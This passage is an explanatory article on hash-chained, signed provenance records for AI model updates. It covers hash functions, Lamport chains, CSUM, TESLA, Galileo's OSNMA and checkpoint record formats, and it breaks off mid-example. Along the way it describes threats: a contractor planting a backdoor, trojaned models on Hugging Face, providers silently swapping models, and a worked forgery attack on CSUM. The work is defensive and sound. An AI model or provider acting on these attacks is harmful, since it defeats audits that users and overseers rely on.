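# Hash-chained provenance for frontier model updates

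## What a chain of signed checkpoints is meant to prove

Hash-chained provenance records how an AI model changes over time. For each new version, the party responsible signs a short record that identifies the version, describes the change and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous record. The resulting chain is meant to let a stranger trace the model in use today back to a version that an outside auditor examined.

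A chain of signed checkpoints is needed because an audit covers one version of a model, and models keep changing. Conventional software has mostly solved this problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a firmware audit refers to the hash of one exact file, so anybody can check later whether a device runs the audited firmware. A hosted AI model usually has only a name. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and OpenAI rolled the change back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term "temporal validity" for the period over which an audit result still accurately describes what a given model name returns. If the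 auditor saw the model before release and the public then got a different version, there is no such period.

### Weights, checkpoints and updates

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes a weight, each checkpoint fills 140 GB. An auditor examines checkpoint V0 (the audited ancestor). An outside contractor then fine-tunes V0 to make it safer and returns V1. Some weeks later, the developer finds a fault and patches V1 to produce V2. To cut running costs, the developer quantizes V2 into V3, the version users talk to. Nobody has audited V3, but its users would like to rely on the audit of V0.

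Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case perhaps examples of refusing dangerous requests. It can shift all 70 billion weights slightly. The contractor could instead have trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights (commonly a LoRA) that changes the model's behavior while the base weights stay fixed. The 140 GB file would then still be byte-for-byte identical to V0, and a check of that file alone would miss the change. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore calls for measurements that verify base and adapter together and preserve the cryptographic tie between them. A patch holds only the differences between two checkpoints. With a patch, the receiver avoids a second 140 GB download but needs the right V1 to reconstruct V2.

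Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes how this works in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own machines. The software groups the weights into blocks, replaces each weight with a low-bit code and stores a scale for each block, so the original weight is roughly the scale times the code. With 4-bit codes, V3 needs 35 GB plus the scales. Choosing the scales involves a small floating-point optimization, so two honest people who quantize the same V2 on different computers can get different files.

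Google divides the making of an AI application into at least three stages: training a large base model, fine-tuning it, and building it into a product. Separate teams or companies usually handle these stages and pass models along through repositories such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. Someone could tamper with a model at any handover.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short output of fixed size, the digest. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a one-line email or the whole of V0. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects an approved function to have three properties, which NIST's *Hash Functions* defines as follows:

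- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one particular input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest.

Rogaway and Shrimpton, in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, split these into seven formal definitions, but the informal versions are enough for following a checkpoint record.

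Cryptographers measure the strength of each property in bits, where *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. NIST rates SHA-256 at 256 bits against preimages and 128 against collisions. Its strength against second preimages falls slightly as the file gets longer, and NIST's formula gives about 225 bits for a 140 GB file. None of these attacks is feasible. Collisions are the easiest to find because the attacker chooses both files, which an insider may be able to exploit. A dishonest contractor who could find collisions might prepare a harmless V1 and a harmful twin with the same digest, submit the harmless one for approval and ship the other. A thief at the hub who wants to replace an existing V1 would have to find a second preimage, which is harder. A chain that has to last for years also needs a way to move to a new hash function, because older ones can become insecure.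 NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

The digests of V1 and V2 don't show how similar the two versions are. Even a tiny patch, such as a change to one weight out of 70 billion, produces a digest that looks as unrelated to the old one as a random file's would.

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterward. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, since the signer cannot easily disown it later. This makes signatures useful to auditors and courts. However, the developer's signature on V1 stays mathematically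 valid after V2 appears.

### Five claims

Someone who says that a model "checks out" could mean any of five things:

1. Integrity: these bytes are unaltered.
2. Endorsement: this party vouched for them.
3. Freshness: this is the newest approved version.
4. Descent: these weights came from those, by the declared changes and no others.
5. Serving: this is the model now answering.

Claims about a model's integrity, endorsement, serving and descent are easy to confuse. When Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing models in April 2025, it wrote that users could verify that the model an application uses is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". That sentence covers integrity and endorsement, but a casual reader could think it also covers serving. In the same announcement, Google made the guarantee conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure, which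 a dispute about descent would call into question.

The integrity claim concerns an attacker on the network between the file and the machine that downloads it. A receiver who has V0's digest from a safe source can detect tampering by hashing the download and comparing the result with that digest. The source must be independent of the file, because a hub that displays both can replace both, and so can anyone who breaks into the hub. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that it had been hit by a cyberattack powered by an AI agent. A breach is not evidence that anyone altered a model, but users who rely on the hub's own digests cannot check independently.

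What the digest covers also matters. The security firm malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face in November 2026, with 2,428 downloads between them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two of them had a Windows trojan in the model file, after the weights. A later update to the chat template, a small script that the software applies to every prompt, triggered the trojan. The repository names stayed the same. A digest of the weights alone would have missed both the trojan and the update.

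Endorsement protects against a dishonest or compromised hub, which can replace a file and its digest but does not hold the developer's private key. It works only if the receiver knows whose key to expect and the signer is honest. The account that uploaded the trojans could have signed them. Liu and Tsai similarly note that a cheating quantizer can validly sign its own backdoored file.

An attack on freshness requires no forgery. Suppose V2 repairs a serious fault in V1. A hub or a network attacker can keep sending V1 with its original signature, and the receiver will find the bytes unaltered and the signature valid. The receiver also needs evidence about time, which neither the digest nor the signature supplies. Designers of update systems therefore treat freshness as a separate goal. *CSUM* (Gangwal and Paliwal, 2024) does this in a scheme for sending software to CubeSats, which are very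 small satellites. Its threat model places the attacker on the radio link and treats both the administrator who writes the updates and the satellite that installs them as trusted.

The descent claim can't rest on that trust, because the fine-tuning contractor is the obvious party to suspect. The contractor received V0 and returned a file that it calls V1. It may have trained on data that nobody agreed to, planted a backdoor (a hidden behavior that some trigger sets off) or started from a different model. Its signature on V1 verifies in all of these cases. Naming V0 as the parent also proves little, since anyone who knows V0's digest can copy it into the record of an unrelated model.

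Quantization ought to be the easy case for descent, because a second party can in principle repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None of the 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to reproduce the file exactly, and all of them omitted the build environment (the compiler, processor architecture and floating-point settings). They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. The disclosed information alone reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. When they added the floating-point setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, 7 of 8 target files matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. So for recent files the obstacle seems to be mostly poor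 record-keeping. Even a perfect match covers only the step from V2 to V3, so it would not reveal a backdoor already in V2.

The developer itself, or whichever company runs the servers, is the party that might make a false serving claim. Users who reach a model through an API, the interface through which programs send it requests, usually see only text. A provider can save money by answering a fraction of requests with an older or smaller model while billing for the advertised one, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response reveals this. The developer of V3 could therefore keep flawless records and still run something else. It may do so without meaning to deceive anyone. Ristea and Mavroudis's baseline case is routine maintenance, in which a provider changes weights, system prompts, safety filters or serving software under a fixed name. They treat separately the provider that deliberately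 tunes a new configuration to match the old one on the tests it expects.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models and found that none offered a way to trace an API response back to the evaluation of the model that produced it. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version as the one it had evaluated, and it received partial credit because some of the reported figures came from other internal versions. The closest thing the paper found to a traceable response was at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment by a hash of its content. This is better than a name, but customers still have to trust that Replicate's servers are running the file with that hash.

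What a chain of signed checkpoints needs to prove depends largely on who holds the weights. *Auditing a Moving Target* excludes organizations that run a model on their own infrastructure. These organizations can hash the file on their own disks, so for them the serving claim amounts to little more than integrity. Customers who use the model through an API cannot hash the file themselves.

### Two things called a hash chain

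The term "hash chain" refers to two different constructions. Lamport (1981), in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, described one of them as a way to log in over a line on which others may be listening. It starts from a secret *s* and a one-way function *h*, and hⁿ(s) means *h* applied *n* times:

```
Set up:   compute h(s), h(h(s)), ..., hⁿ(s); give the receiver v₀ = hⁿ(s)
Release:  on occasion i, send vᵢ = hⁿ⁻ⁱ(s)
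Check:    h(vᵢ) must equal vᵢ₋₁, the last value accepted
```

Lamport took *n* to be 1,000. The user sends h⁹⁹⁹(s) at the first login, h⁹⁹⁸(s) at the second, and so on back toward the secret *s*. An eavesdropper who has recorded every value so far cannot produce the next, because that would require finding a preimage. Resending an old value also fails, because the receiver accepts only the next one. If values accompany updates instead of logins, a new value shows that the holder of the secret has released something since the last one. It does not show what was released, because the holder computes the whole chain before V1 or V2 exists, so no value in it can contain their digests. Tying a value to a particular file takes an extra step. The chain also runs out after *n* releases, and anyone who steals *s* can compute every value still to come.

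The other construction runs forward. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to stop a time-stamping service from back-dating documents, even one that colluded with its customers. Their answer was to put data from the previous certificate, including a hash, into each new one. For checkpoints, with H for the hash function, the same idea looks like this:

```
Start:    R₀ = signed record of H(V0) and "audited"
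Extend:   Rᵢ = signed record of H(Vi), H(Rᵢ₋₁) and a description of the change
Check:    each signature verifies, and each Rᵢ contains the true digest of Rᵢ₋₁
```

R₁ contains the digest of R₀, so its author must already have had R₀. If someone later edits R₀, perhaps to name different weights as the audited ones, its digest no longer matches the copy inside R₁. Updating R₁ to match changes its own digest, which then no longer matches the copy inside R₂, and so on up the chain. Anyone who has kept the 32-byte digest of R₃ can therefore detect a change to any earlier record. Inserting a new document into an existing sequence would require a hash collision, and Haber and Stornetta note that this protection of the order does not depend on the signatures. Someone who stole the developer's signing key could write new records, but could not alter old ones without the holders of later digests noticing.

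Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed linking records in this way from the training data, through the weights and their quantization, to each individual answer. It was one author's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired in October 2026. The draft lists false claims that a quantized model derives from a particular original as a threat, and addresses them with a further signed record containing both digests and the error in each layer. Liu and Tsai object that such records establish who made a file and with what tool, but do not let an independent party confirm that the file is the faithful output of its stated source. This objection applies to any record chain, because the links fix only what the signers claimed and in what order, and will preserve a false statement about how V1 came from V0.

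Haber and Stornetta identified one remaining way to cheat, which is to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Their time-stamping service had many customers, each holding certificates that a challenger could ask to see. By contrast, a developer whose model has four versions needs only four records to create a second history. If it controls all the signing keys, it can show one chain to the auditor and another to everyone else. A genuine chain can also be out of date, since one that stops at R₁ still passes every check long after R₂ and R₃ exist. A receiver who wants the newest version therefore needs separate evidence of time. A backward chain can supply that evidence for the updates that arrive.

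## How a one-way hash chain authenticates a stream of updates

Lamport's backward chain protects logins from eavesdroppers and from intruders who read the computer's password file. Storing only the hash of a password is enough to stop the intruder. An eavesdropper still learns the password when the user sends it, so the user needs a new password for every login, and the computer needs a way to check each one.

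Lamport considered two simpler solutions. The computer could store the hashes of all 1,000 passwords, but both sides would have to store 1,000 values. Or the user could send the hash of the next password during each session, but one garbled message would leave the computer unable to check the next login. The chain avoids both problems because the computer needs only the last accepted password to check the next one.

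The stored value does not have to be secret, because a thief who copies it can check the next password but cannot produce it. The six-digit codes that many phone apps display do require the server to keep a secret. *T/Key* (2017) explains that the phone and the server compute those codes from the same key, so anyone who copies the server's key can generate them too. Lamport's first value must still reach the computer unaltered, and he suggested that the user copy it from the screen and carry it to the computer center.

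The chain also works when values are skipped. If the computer last accepted password 374 and then receives password 377, it can hash the new value three times and compare the result with password 374. Lamport used this to deal with crashes. A computer restored from a backup may be set to accept a password that an eavesdropper has already recorded. If users log in at most once an hour and the backup is less than two hours old, the computer can request the password two places later, which the user cannot have sent yet. A device that receives software updates has the same problem after a restore, because it loses its record of which updates it has already accepted.

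Lamport later called the idea "a cute hack" and noted that it became the basis of the S/KEY login system and of PayWord, a scheme for very small payments.

### CSUM: from passwords to updates

Unlike a password, an update has content that must be protected. If a developer simply sent the next chain value alongside a file, an attacker could intercept both and attach the value to a different file. CSUM, Gangwal and Paliwal's CubeSat scheme, addresses this by hiding the chain value so that the satellite can recover it only from the right file.

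The administrator picks a random seed, hashes it *n* times and stores the result on the satellite, normally before launch. This value is the trust anchor. Each update then works as follows, where SUP is the software update package, TT is the token sent with it, and AT_prev and AT_curr are the last accepted chain value and the next one:

```
Anchor:   the satellite stores AT_prev = hⁿ(seed)
Send:     SUP and TT = AT_curr ⊕ h(SUP ‖ AT_prev)
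Recover:  AT_curr = TT ⊕ h(SUP ‖ AT_prev)
Check:    h(AT_curr) must equal AT_prev
Accept:   install SUP; AT_curr becomes the new AT_prev
```

The symbol ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so XORing with the same string twice restores the original. The satellite hashes the file it received together with AT_prev, then XORs the result with the token to get AT_curr. If someone has changed the file, this gives a meaningless value that fails the check.

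Gangwal and Paliwal work through a chain of length three, in which T₁ = h(seed), T₂ = h(T₁) and T₃ = h(T₂). The satellite starts with T₃.

| | First update (sw1) | Second update (sw2) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite holds | T₃ | T₂ |
| Token sent | T₂ ⊕ h(sw1 ‖ T₃) | T₁ ⊕ h(sw2 ‖ T₂) |
| Satellite recovers | T₂ | T₁ |
| Check | h(T₂) = T₃ | h(T₁) = T₂ |

A chain of three therefore supports two updates. The seed could authorize a third, but the design reserves that use for extreme cases such as wiping the satellite.

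A replay attack fails. If someone resends sw1 after the satellite has moved on to T₂, the satellite combines the old token with h(sw1 ‖ T₂) instead of h(sw1 ‖ T₃) and gets a meaningless value. Signatures can give the same protection if the signed data includes a version number.

### Is hashing really 61 times faster?

Gangwal and Paliwal's case for CSUM is mostly about efficiency. They report that it checks 50,000 consecutive updates in 0.81 seconds, adds 256 bits to each update whatever its size, and relies on hashing that is at least 61 times faster than verifying a signature. The only test machine they name is a Lenovo laptop. They timed SHA-256 and 2048-bit RSA signatures on four ordinary programs ranging from 1.58 MB to 15.09 MB.

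The hashing times look wrong. The largest file reportedly took 0.110 milliseconds, or about 137 GB per second, which is far faster than a laptop can compute SHA-256. The smallest file took longer (0.161 milliseconds), although a hash function has to process every byte. Perhaps the timed code did not hash the whole file.

By contrast, the signature times seem to be mostly the time needed to hash the files. Verification took 1.68 milliseconds for the smallest file and 19.88 for the largest, or roughly 0.8 to 0.9 GB per second. The largest file is about ten times the size of the smallest and took about twelve times as long. RSA works on a short digest and takes the same time for any file, so a verification time that grows with file size must come mostly from computing that digest.

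CSUM has to hash the file as well. For a file of *L* bytes and a hashing speed of *r* bytes per second, the two checks cost:

```
Signature:  L/r + one public-key operation
CSUM:       L/r + one hash of a 32-byte value
```

The second term doesn't depend on file size in either scheme, so the relative difference between the two times shrinks as the file grows. At the signature-checking rate for the largest file, hashing a 140 GB checkpoint would take about three minutes under either scheme, and the RSA operation would add less than two milliseconds.

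The figure of 61 is also hard to derive from the individual timings, which give a ratio of about 10 for the smallest file and about 180 for the largest. The 50,000 checks in 0.81 seconds took 16 microseconds each, a tenth of the reported time for hashing the smallest program, so the test must have used tiny payloads or left the payload out.

A CSUM token saves a small amount of bandwidth, since it takes 32 bytes and an RSA signature of this size takes 256. At 9.6 kilobits per second, the low end of the CubeSat data rates quoted in the paper, the difference is about a fifth of a second. The paper also gives the daily throughput of one CubeSat project, ThingSat, as about 1,500 KB. At that rate the 15.09 MB file would take about ten days to arrive, so saving a few milliseconds on checking it would matter little.

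### Whoever can check an update can forge one

Lamport's anchor can be public. CSUM's cannot, and Gangwal and Paliwal accordingly ask for an encrypted connection when the administrator sends it to the ground station. They do not set out the following attack, but it follows directly from their equations. Suppose an attacker knows AT_prev and intercepts SUP and TT on their way to the satellite:

```
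1.  AT_curr = TT ⊕ h(SUP ‖ AT_prev)
2.  TT′ = AT_curr ⊕ h(SUP′ ‖ AT_prev), for any SUP′ the attacker likes
```

The attacker blocks the genuine update and sends SUP′ with TT′. The satellite recovers the genuine AT_curr, finds that its hash equals AT_prev, installs the attacker's file, and reports "Update successful". Its chain has moved forward as the administrator expects, so the next genuine update will install normally, and nothing in the protocol reveals the swap. The attacker now knows the new AT_prev and can repeat the attack on the next update.

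An attacker who has recorded the traffic can compute the current chain value from an old one. The attacker computes T₂ from T₃ and the first update, then T₁ from T₂ and the second update, and so on. The updates travel unencrypted, so recording them requires only a radio.

Gangwal and Paliwal acknowledge in their security analysis that someone who correctly guessed AT_prev could extract AT_curr, but they dismiss the risk because a guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Every receiver already holds AT_prev, however, and has no need to guess. Their integrity proof has a similar gap, because it considers an attacker who changes the file but not the token. They also argue that someone who breaks into a satellite can only validate tokens and read the next one when it comes. CSUM is still better than a fixed shared key, which would let a thief forge updates at any time, because the thief of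 a CSUM token has to wait for a genuine update and intercept it.

This may be acceptable for a single satellite and an operator who trusts it, but it is much less acceptable for AI models. Suppose a developer gave the same anchor to a thousand companies that run V1, then published V2 with one token. Any of those companies that also relayed the download to others, for instance by running a mirror, could replace V2 with its own file.

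The developer could instead keep a separate chain for each receiver, as CSUM requires for satellites. Each chain would need little storage (3.2 KB for 100 values), and all receivers could download the same weights with different 32-byte tokens. However, the developer would have to enroll each receiver and deliver its anchor in secret, which doesn't suit a public hub where strangers download files. Gangwal and Paliwal leave updates for groups of satellites to future work.

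Separate chains would still not give an auditor evidence. Once a receiver has accepted V2, it has both chain values and can compute a valid token for any other file. It could then claim that the developer sent that file, and the developer could deny sending a file that it did send.

### TESLA: keys that come late

Messages are usually authenticated with a shared secret by using a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and a key. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that it matches. With many receivers, this method has the same flaw as CSUM, since each of them holds the key and could impersonate the sender to the rest. *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) solves this by having the sender keep a key secret while using it and publish it only after receivers have stopped accepting new messages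 tagged with it.

The sender divides time into intervals and prepares a one-way hash chain of keys, one for each interval. It signs the first key, K₀, with an ordinary digital signature. The protocol then runs as follows:

```
Prepare:   choose K_N at random; Kᵢ = F(Kᵢ₊₁) down to K₀
Send:      in interval i, send message M, the number i and a MAC of M made with Kᵢ
On receipt: store M only if the sender cannot yet have disclosed Kᵢ
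Disclose:  in interval i + d, the sender publishes Kᵢ
Check:     hash Kᵢ back to a key already trusted, then recompute the MAC
```

(In the full protocol the sender derives a separate MAC key from each Kᵢ, so that it never uses one key for two purposes.)

Suppose a developer uses one-hour intervals and a delay *d* of two intervals. At 10:20 it broadcasts a short record containing the digest of V2 and a MAC made with the key K₁₀, which it will publish at 12:00. A receiver knows that its own clock is at most five minutes slow. If the record arrives when that clock shows 10:25, the developer's clock shows 10:30 at the latest and K₁₀ is still secret, so the receiver stores the record. If the record arrives at 11:57, the developer's clock could already show 12:02. K₁₀ may then be public and anyone could have written the record, so the receiver discards it. The weights can arrive at any time and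 by any route because the receiver can check them against the digest.

TESLA therefore needs loosely synchronized clocks, though a receiver strictly needs only an upper limit on how far its clock lags behind the sender's. To get one, it notes its own time, sends a request and receives the sender's time in an authenticated reply. The difference between the two times, plus an allowance for drift, is a safe limit. If the request travels slowly, the limit will be too high, and the receiver may reject genuine messages but will not accept false ones. But a receiver that underestimates its lag can accept forgeries made with keys that are already public. For similar reasons, Perrig and colleagues warn against announcing a change to the disclosure schedule within the stream itself. A receiver that missed the announcement would keep using the old schedule.

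A single TESLA chain serves any number of receivers, who need not trust one another. Its creators designed it for live streams, where a sender emits many packets a second and signing each one would take too much computation. They estimated that symmetric cryptography, which TESLA mainly uses, is three to five orders of magnitude more efficient than public-key cryptography. A developer who releases a few checkpoints a year can easily sign each one. With TESLA, the developer would also have to send K₁₀ separately if it had nothing else to broadcast at noon, because receivers cannot authenticate the last message of a stream until its key arrives.

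A more serious drawback for provenance is that TESLA, like CSUM, leaves no proof for third parties. Once K₁₀ is public, anyone can produce a valid MAC for any record dated to that interval. A receiver that stored the real record before then can be sure it is authentic, but cannot convince an auditor who was not receiving the stream at the time.

Quantum computers might be a reason to accept these drawbacks. A large one could break the signatures in common use, while hash functions would need only longer outputs. In *RoSym*, Nikbakht Bideh and Gehrmann (2022) make this argument for small connected devices, on which they considered the available quantum-resistant signatures too slow and too large. A server that can load 140 GB of weights can handle a larger signature. Even for small devices, 13 of the 17 earlier update schemes in their comparison use public-key cryptography at least in part,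 typically by signing one value and using hashes to extend the signature to many packets.

### Galileo's navigation messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, may be the largest public deployment of TESLA. It uses TESLA to authenticate the messages that give receivers each satellite's position and clock time. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025.

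Galileo's messages had too little spare room for individual signatures. According to berthub.eu's *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm*, each message carries 128 bits of content and had about 40 bits to spare, whereas even the smallest elliptic-curve signatures take hundreds of bits. Signing each set of 15 messages once would not have worked either, because receivers rarely get a complete set. The resulting design, described in *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025), uses 40 bits every two seconds to carry 40-bit tags. The key for a tag follows 30 seconds later, or 330 seconds later for some tags.

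These delays determine how accurate a receiver's clock has to be. Under the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024), a receiver synchronized to within 30 seconds may use all the tags. One synchronized less closely, but still to within 330 seconds, may use only the slow tags, and a receiver with a worse clock must not use the service.

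Getting the time safely is hard for a device that normally gets it from satellites. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) notes that receivers can extract Galileo's system time from the signals they receive, but an attacker would fake those same signals.

An attacker who set a receiver's clock back could send it false data authenticated with keys that are already public. The guidelines therefore require the receiver to compare the broadcast time with its own clock and to stop processing if the two differ by 15 seconds or more (165 for slow tags only). *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) explains that a self-driving car can consult a time server continuously, while an aircraft may depend on an accurate onboard clock that technicians check during maintenance. An attacker can also delay messages to and from a time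 server.

In return, receivers have no secrets to protect. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* requires them to preserve the integrity of the stored keys but not their confidentiality. CSUM lacks this property, which allows one chain to serve receivers worldwide. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA functionality.

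The service authenticates only the content of the messages. A receiver calculates its position from both the messages and the signals' travel times, and the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists the travel-time part, called ranging, as unauthenticated. The document also restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems complement it.

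### Missed updates and exhausted chains

A TESLA receiver that misses a key can compute it from any later one, just as Lamport's computer could skip passwords. Galileo receivers do this routinely. CSUM receivers cannot, because CSUM hides the chain values. A satellite that misses the first update still holds T₃ and cannot unwrap the second, because that requires T₂, which was hidden in the first. It rejects every later update until someone resends the missing one. Gangwal and Paliwal do not treat this as a problem because they assume a reliable link. It might not be a problem for model updates sent as patches either, since a receiver needs V1 before it can apply the patch that produces V2.

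To catch up, a receiver must compute one hash for every value it missed. An attacker can exploit this by sending a bogus key that appears to come from far ahead in the chain, forcing the receiver to compute many hashes before it can reject the key. Perrig and colleagues suggest limiting the jump to, for example, 16 places and having the receiver lower the limit after each failure.

Even an honest catch-up takes a lot of hashing when the chain is very long. In *Efficient Constructions for One-Way Hash Chains*, Hu, Jakobsson and Perrig consider a network of small sensors that uses one value a second for ten years, or about 315 million values. At one millisecond per hash, a sensor that joins near the end needs about 3.65 days to hash back to the start. (Their table gives 219 days, which is 60 times too long and looks like a unit conversion error.) Their "Sandwich-chain" attaches a side chain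 of 1,800 values to each value of a main chain, and uses another chain to authenticate the end of each side chain. A newcomer has to hash only along the main chain, which takes less than three minutes.

The sender also needs memory or computation, because it releases the values in the reverse of the order in which it computes them. It can store all *n* values, or store only the seed and recompute up to *n* hashes for each release. Known methods that store a changing selection of values reduce both the memory and the work per release to about log *n*. Hu and colleagues' second design, the "Comb Skipchain", also uses about log *n* memory but makes the work per release constant.

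They also point out that the longer a plain chain is, the better the chance that an attacker who computes a chain from a random seed will hit some value in the genuine one. Including each value's position in the hash removes this advantage. Galileo hashes the time into each key, which should have the same effect.

Model updates hardly need any of these refinements. A developer who released a checkpoint every week for ten years would use about 520 values, which any laptop can recompute from the seed almost instantly. Even a developer who released one value a day to prove that an approval still stands would need only 3,650 over the same period.

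Every chain eventually runs out, and its replacement needs its own trusted start. In Lamport's scheme, the user has to choose a new secret and deliver a new first value to the computer, and Lamport advised doing this regularly anyway. With CSUM, an ordinary update cannot safely carry the new anchor, because updates are unencrypted and the anchor has to stay secret. Gangwal and Paliwal cite other researchers' methods for restarting a chain and say these could extend their own work.

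Before the current chain ends, Galileo broadcasts the first key of the next chain with a digital signature. Receivers verify the signature and switch chains at the set time. The operator can also revoke a chain early and replace it in the same way. Even the best-known use of TESLA therefore relies on ordinary signatures whenever a chain begins. Galileo uses them sparingly because it has few bits to spare, but a developer with four checkpoints to publish can simply sign a record for each.

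## How checkpoint records are linked and signed

A developer can sign either a checkpoint's digest, which shows that the developer endorsed those bytes, or a written statement about the checkpoint. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a security framework for software supply chains, calls such a signed statement an "attestation". A checkpoint record is an attestation that also contains the digest of the previous record.

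### What goes into a record

The record for checkpoint Vi has nine fields:

```
version      i
weights      H(Vi)
previous     H(Rᵢ₋₁); empty in R₀
change       what the signer did to the previous checkpoint
code         digest of the scripts and software environment
data         digest of the training data
evaluation   digest of the test results
time         when the signer wrote the record
signature    by a named signer, over all the fields above
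```

The "previous" digest covers the earlier record's signature as well as its text, so nobody can replace the contractor's signature on R₁ without breaking the link in R₂.

The "weights" field also has to cover adapters, chat templates and tokenizers (which split text into the units a model reads), so in practice it holds a single digest of a list of all the model's files. The signer and verifier must write that list identically, because two JSON files with the same entries in a different order have different digests. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends converting the list to a canonical form before signing it.

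The code, data and evaluation fields describe how the signer made and tested the checkpoint. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) suggests recording the dataset versions and how the developer sampled from them, the training scripts, the software libraries, the type of chip, the random seeds and a checksum of the training log. The paper notes that developers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the model.

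A digest lets the developer commit to a private dataset without publishing it. If an auditor later asks for the data, the developer hands it over, and the auditor checks that its hash matches the value in the record. But a digest hides only what outsiders cannot guess. Tan and colleagues would hash the training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and an outsider could hash common combinations until one matched the digest. A developer who wants to keep the settings secret has to add a long random value to them before hashing.

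In the running example, the four records might look like this:

| | R₀ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | H(V0) | H(V1) | H(V2) | H(V3) |
| Previous | none | H(R₀) | H(R₁) | H(R₂) |
| Change | none (audited) | fine-tuned for safety | patched a fault | quantized to 4 bits |
| Code | test scripts | training scripts | patching tool | quantizer and build settings |
| Data | none | examples of refusals | examples of the fault | none |
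| Evaluation | audit report | safety tests | tests of the repair | comparison with V2 |
| Signer | auditor | contractor | developer | developer |

### Checking the chain from V3 back to V0

Suppose a company has downloaded V3 and its four records. It also needs the auditor's public key, the audit report, and a list of whose signatures it accepts for each kind of change. The check then goes backward:

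```
1.  Hash the model's files.
      The result must equal the weights digest in R₃.
2.  For i = 3, then 2, then 1:
      the signature on Rᵢ must verify with a key accepted for that change;
      H(Rᵢ₋₁) must equal the "previous" field in Rᵢ;
      the version in Rᵢ must be one higher than in Rᵢ₋₁;
      the time in Rᵢ must not be earlier than in Rᵢ₋₁.
3.  The signature on R₀ must verify with the auditor's key, and
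      H(V0) in R₀ must equal the digest in the audit report.
```

The company hashes only 35 GB of weights and a few kilobytes of records. Hashing the weights would take less than a minute at the speed implied by Gangwal and Paliwal's laptop timings. The company doesn't need V0, V1 or V2, which the developer may have deleted.

The list of accepted signers matters because anyone with a key pair can write an R₄ that links correctly to R₃. CoSAI therefore has users decide which identities they trust before they validate any signature. The auditor should compute H(V0) from the file it tested. If it copies the digest from the developer, the chain may begin with a checkpoint that nobody examined.

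Many models will arrive with records missing. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that admits, quarantines or blocks each model before it enters a company's systems. It quarantines a model when the evidence is insufficient. Their paper is a position paper, and they have not yet measured how many harmless models the gate would delay.

If the check succeeds, the company knows its history matches that of anyone else who holds the same digest of R₃, because changing any earlier record would have changed that digest.

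The company also knows the order in which people wrote the records, since nobody could have written R₂ without the digest of R₁. But a developer could train several checkpoints in any order, then write all their records in one afternoon and fill in plausible dates. To rule that out, someone outside the company has to time-stamp each record when it appears.

Finally, the company knows who made each statement, which is useful when something goes wrong. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI, gives the example of a dataset that has become too old. He explains that a tool called GUAC could read the signed records and list every model in production that depends on the dataset. Similarly, if the contractor's refusal examples turned out to contain poisoned data, the digest in R₁ would identify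 them and the links would show that V2 and V3 came later in the same line.

### An unrelated model passes every check

Now suppose the developer cannot repair the fault in V1. It takes a model X of the same size, which it trained separately and which no auditor has seen. In R₂ it puts H(X) in the "weights" field, H(R₁) in the "previous" field and "patched a fault" in the "change" field, and signs. It then quantizes X, calls the result V3 and writes R₃ as usual. The company's check goes as follows:

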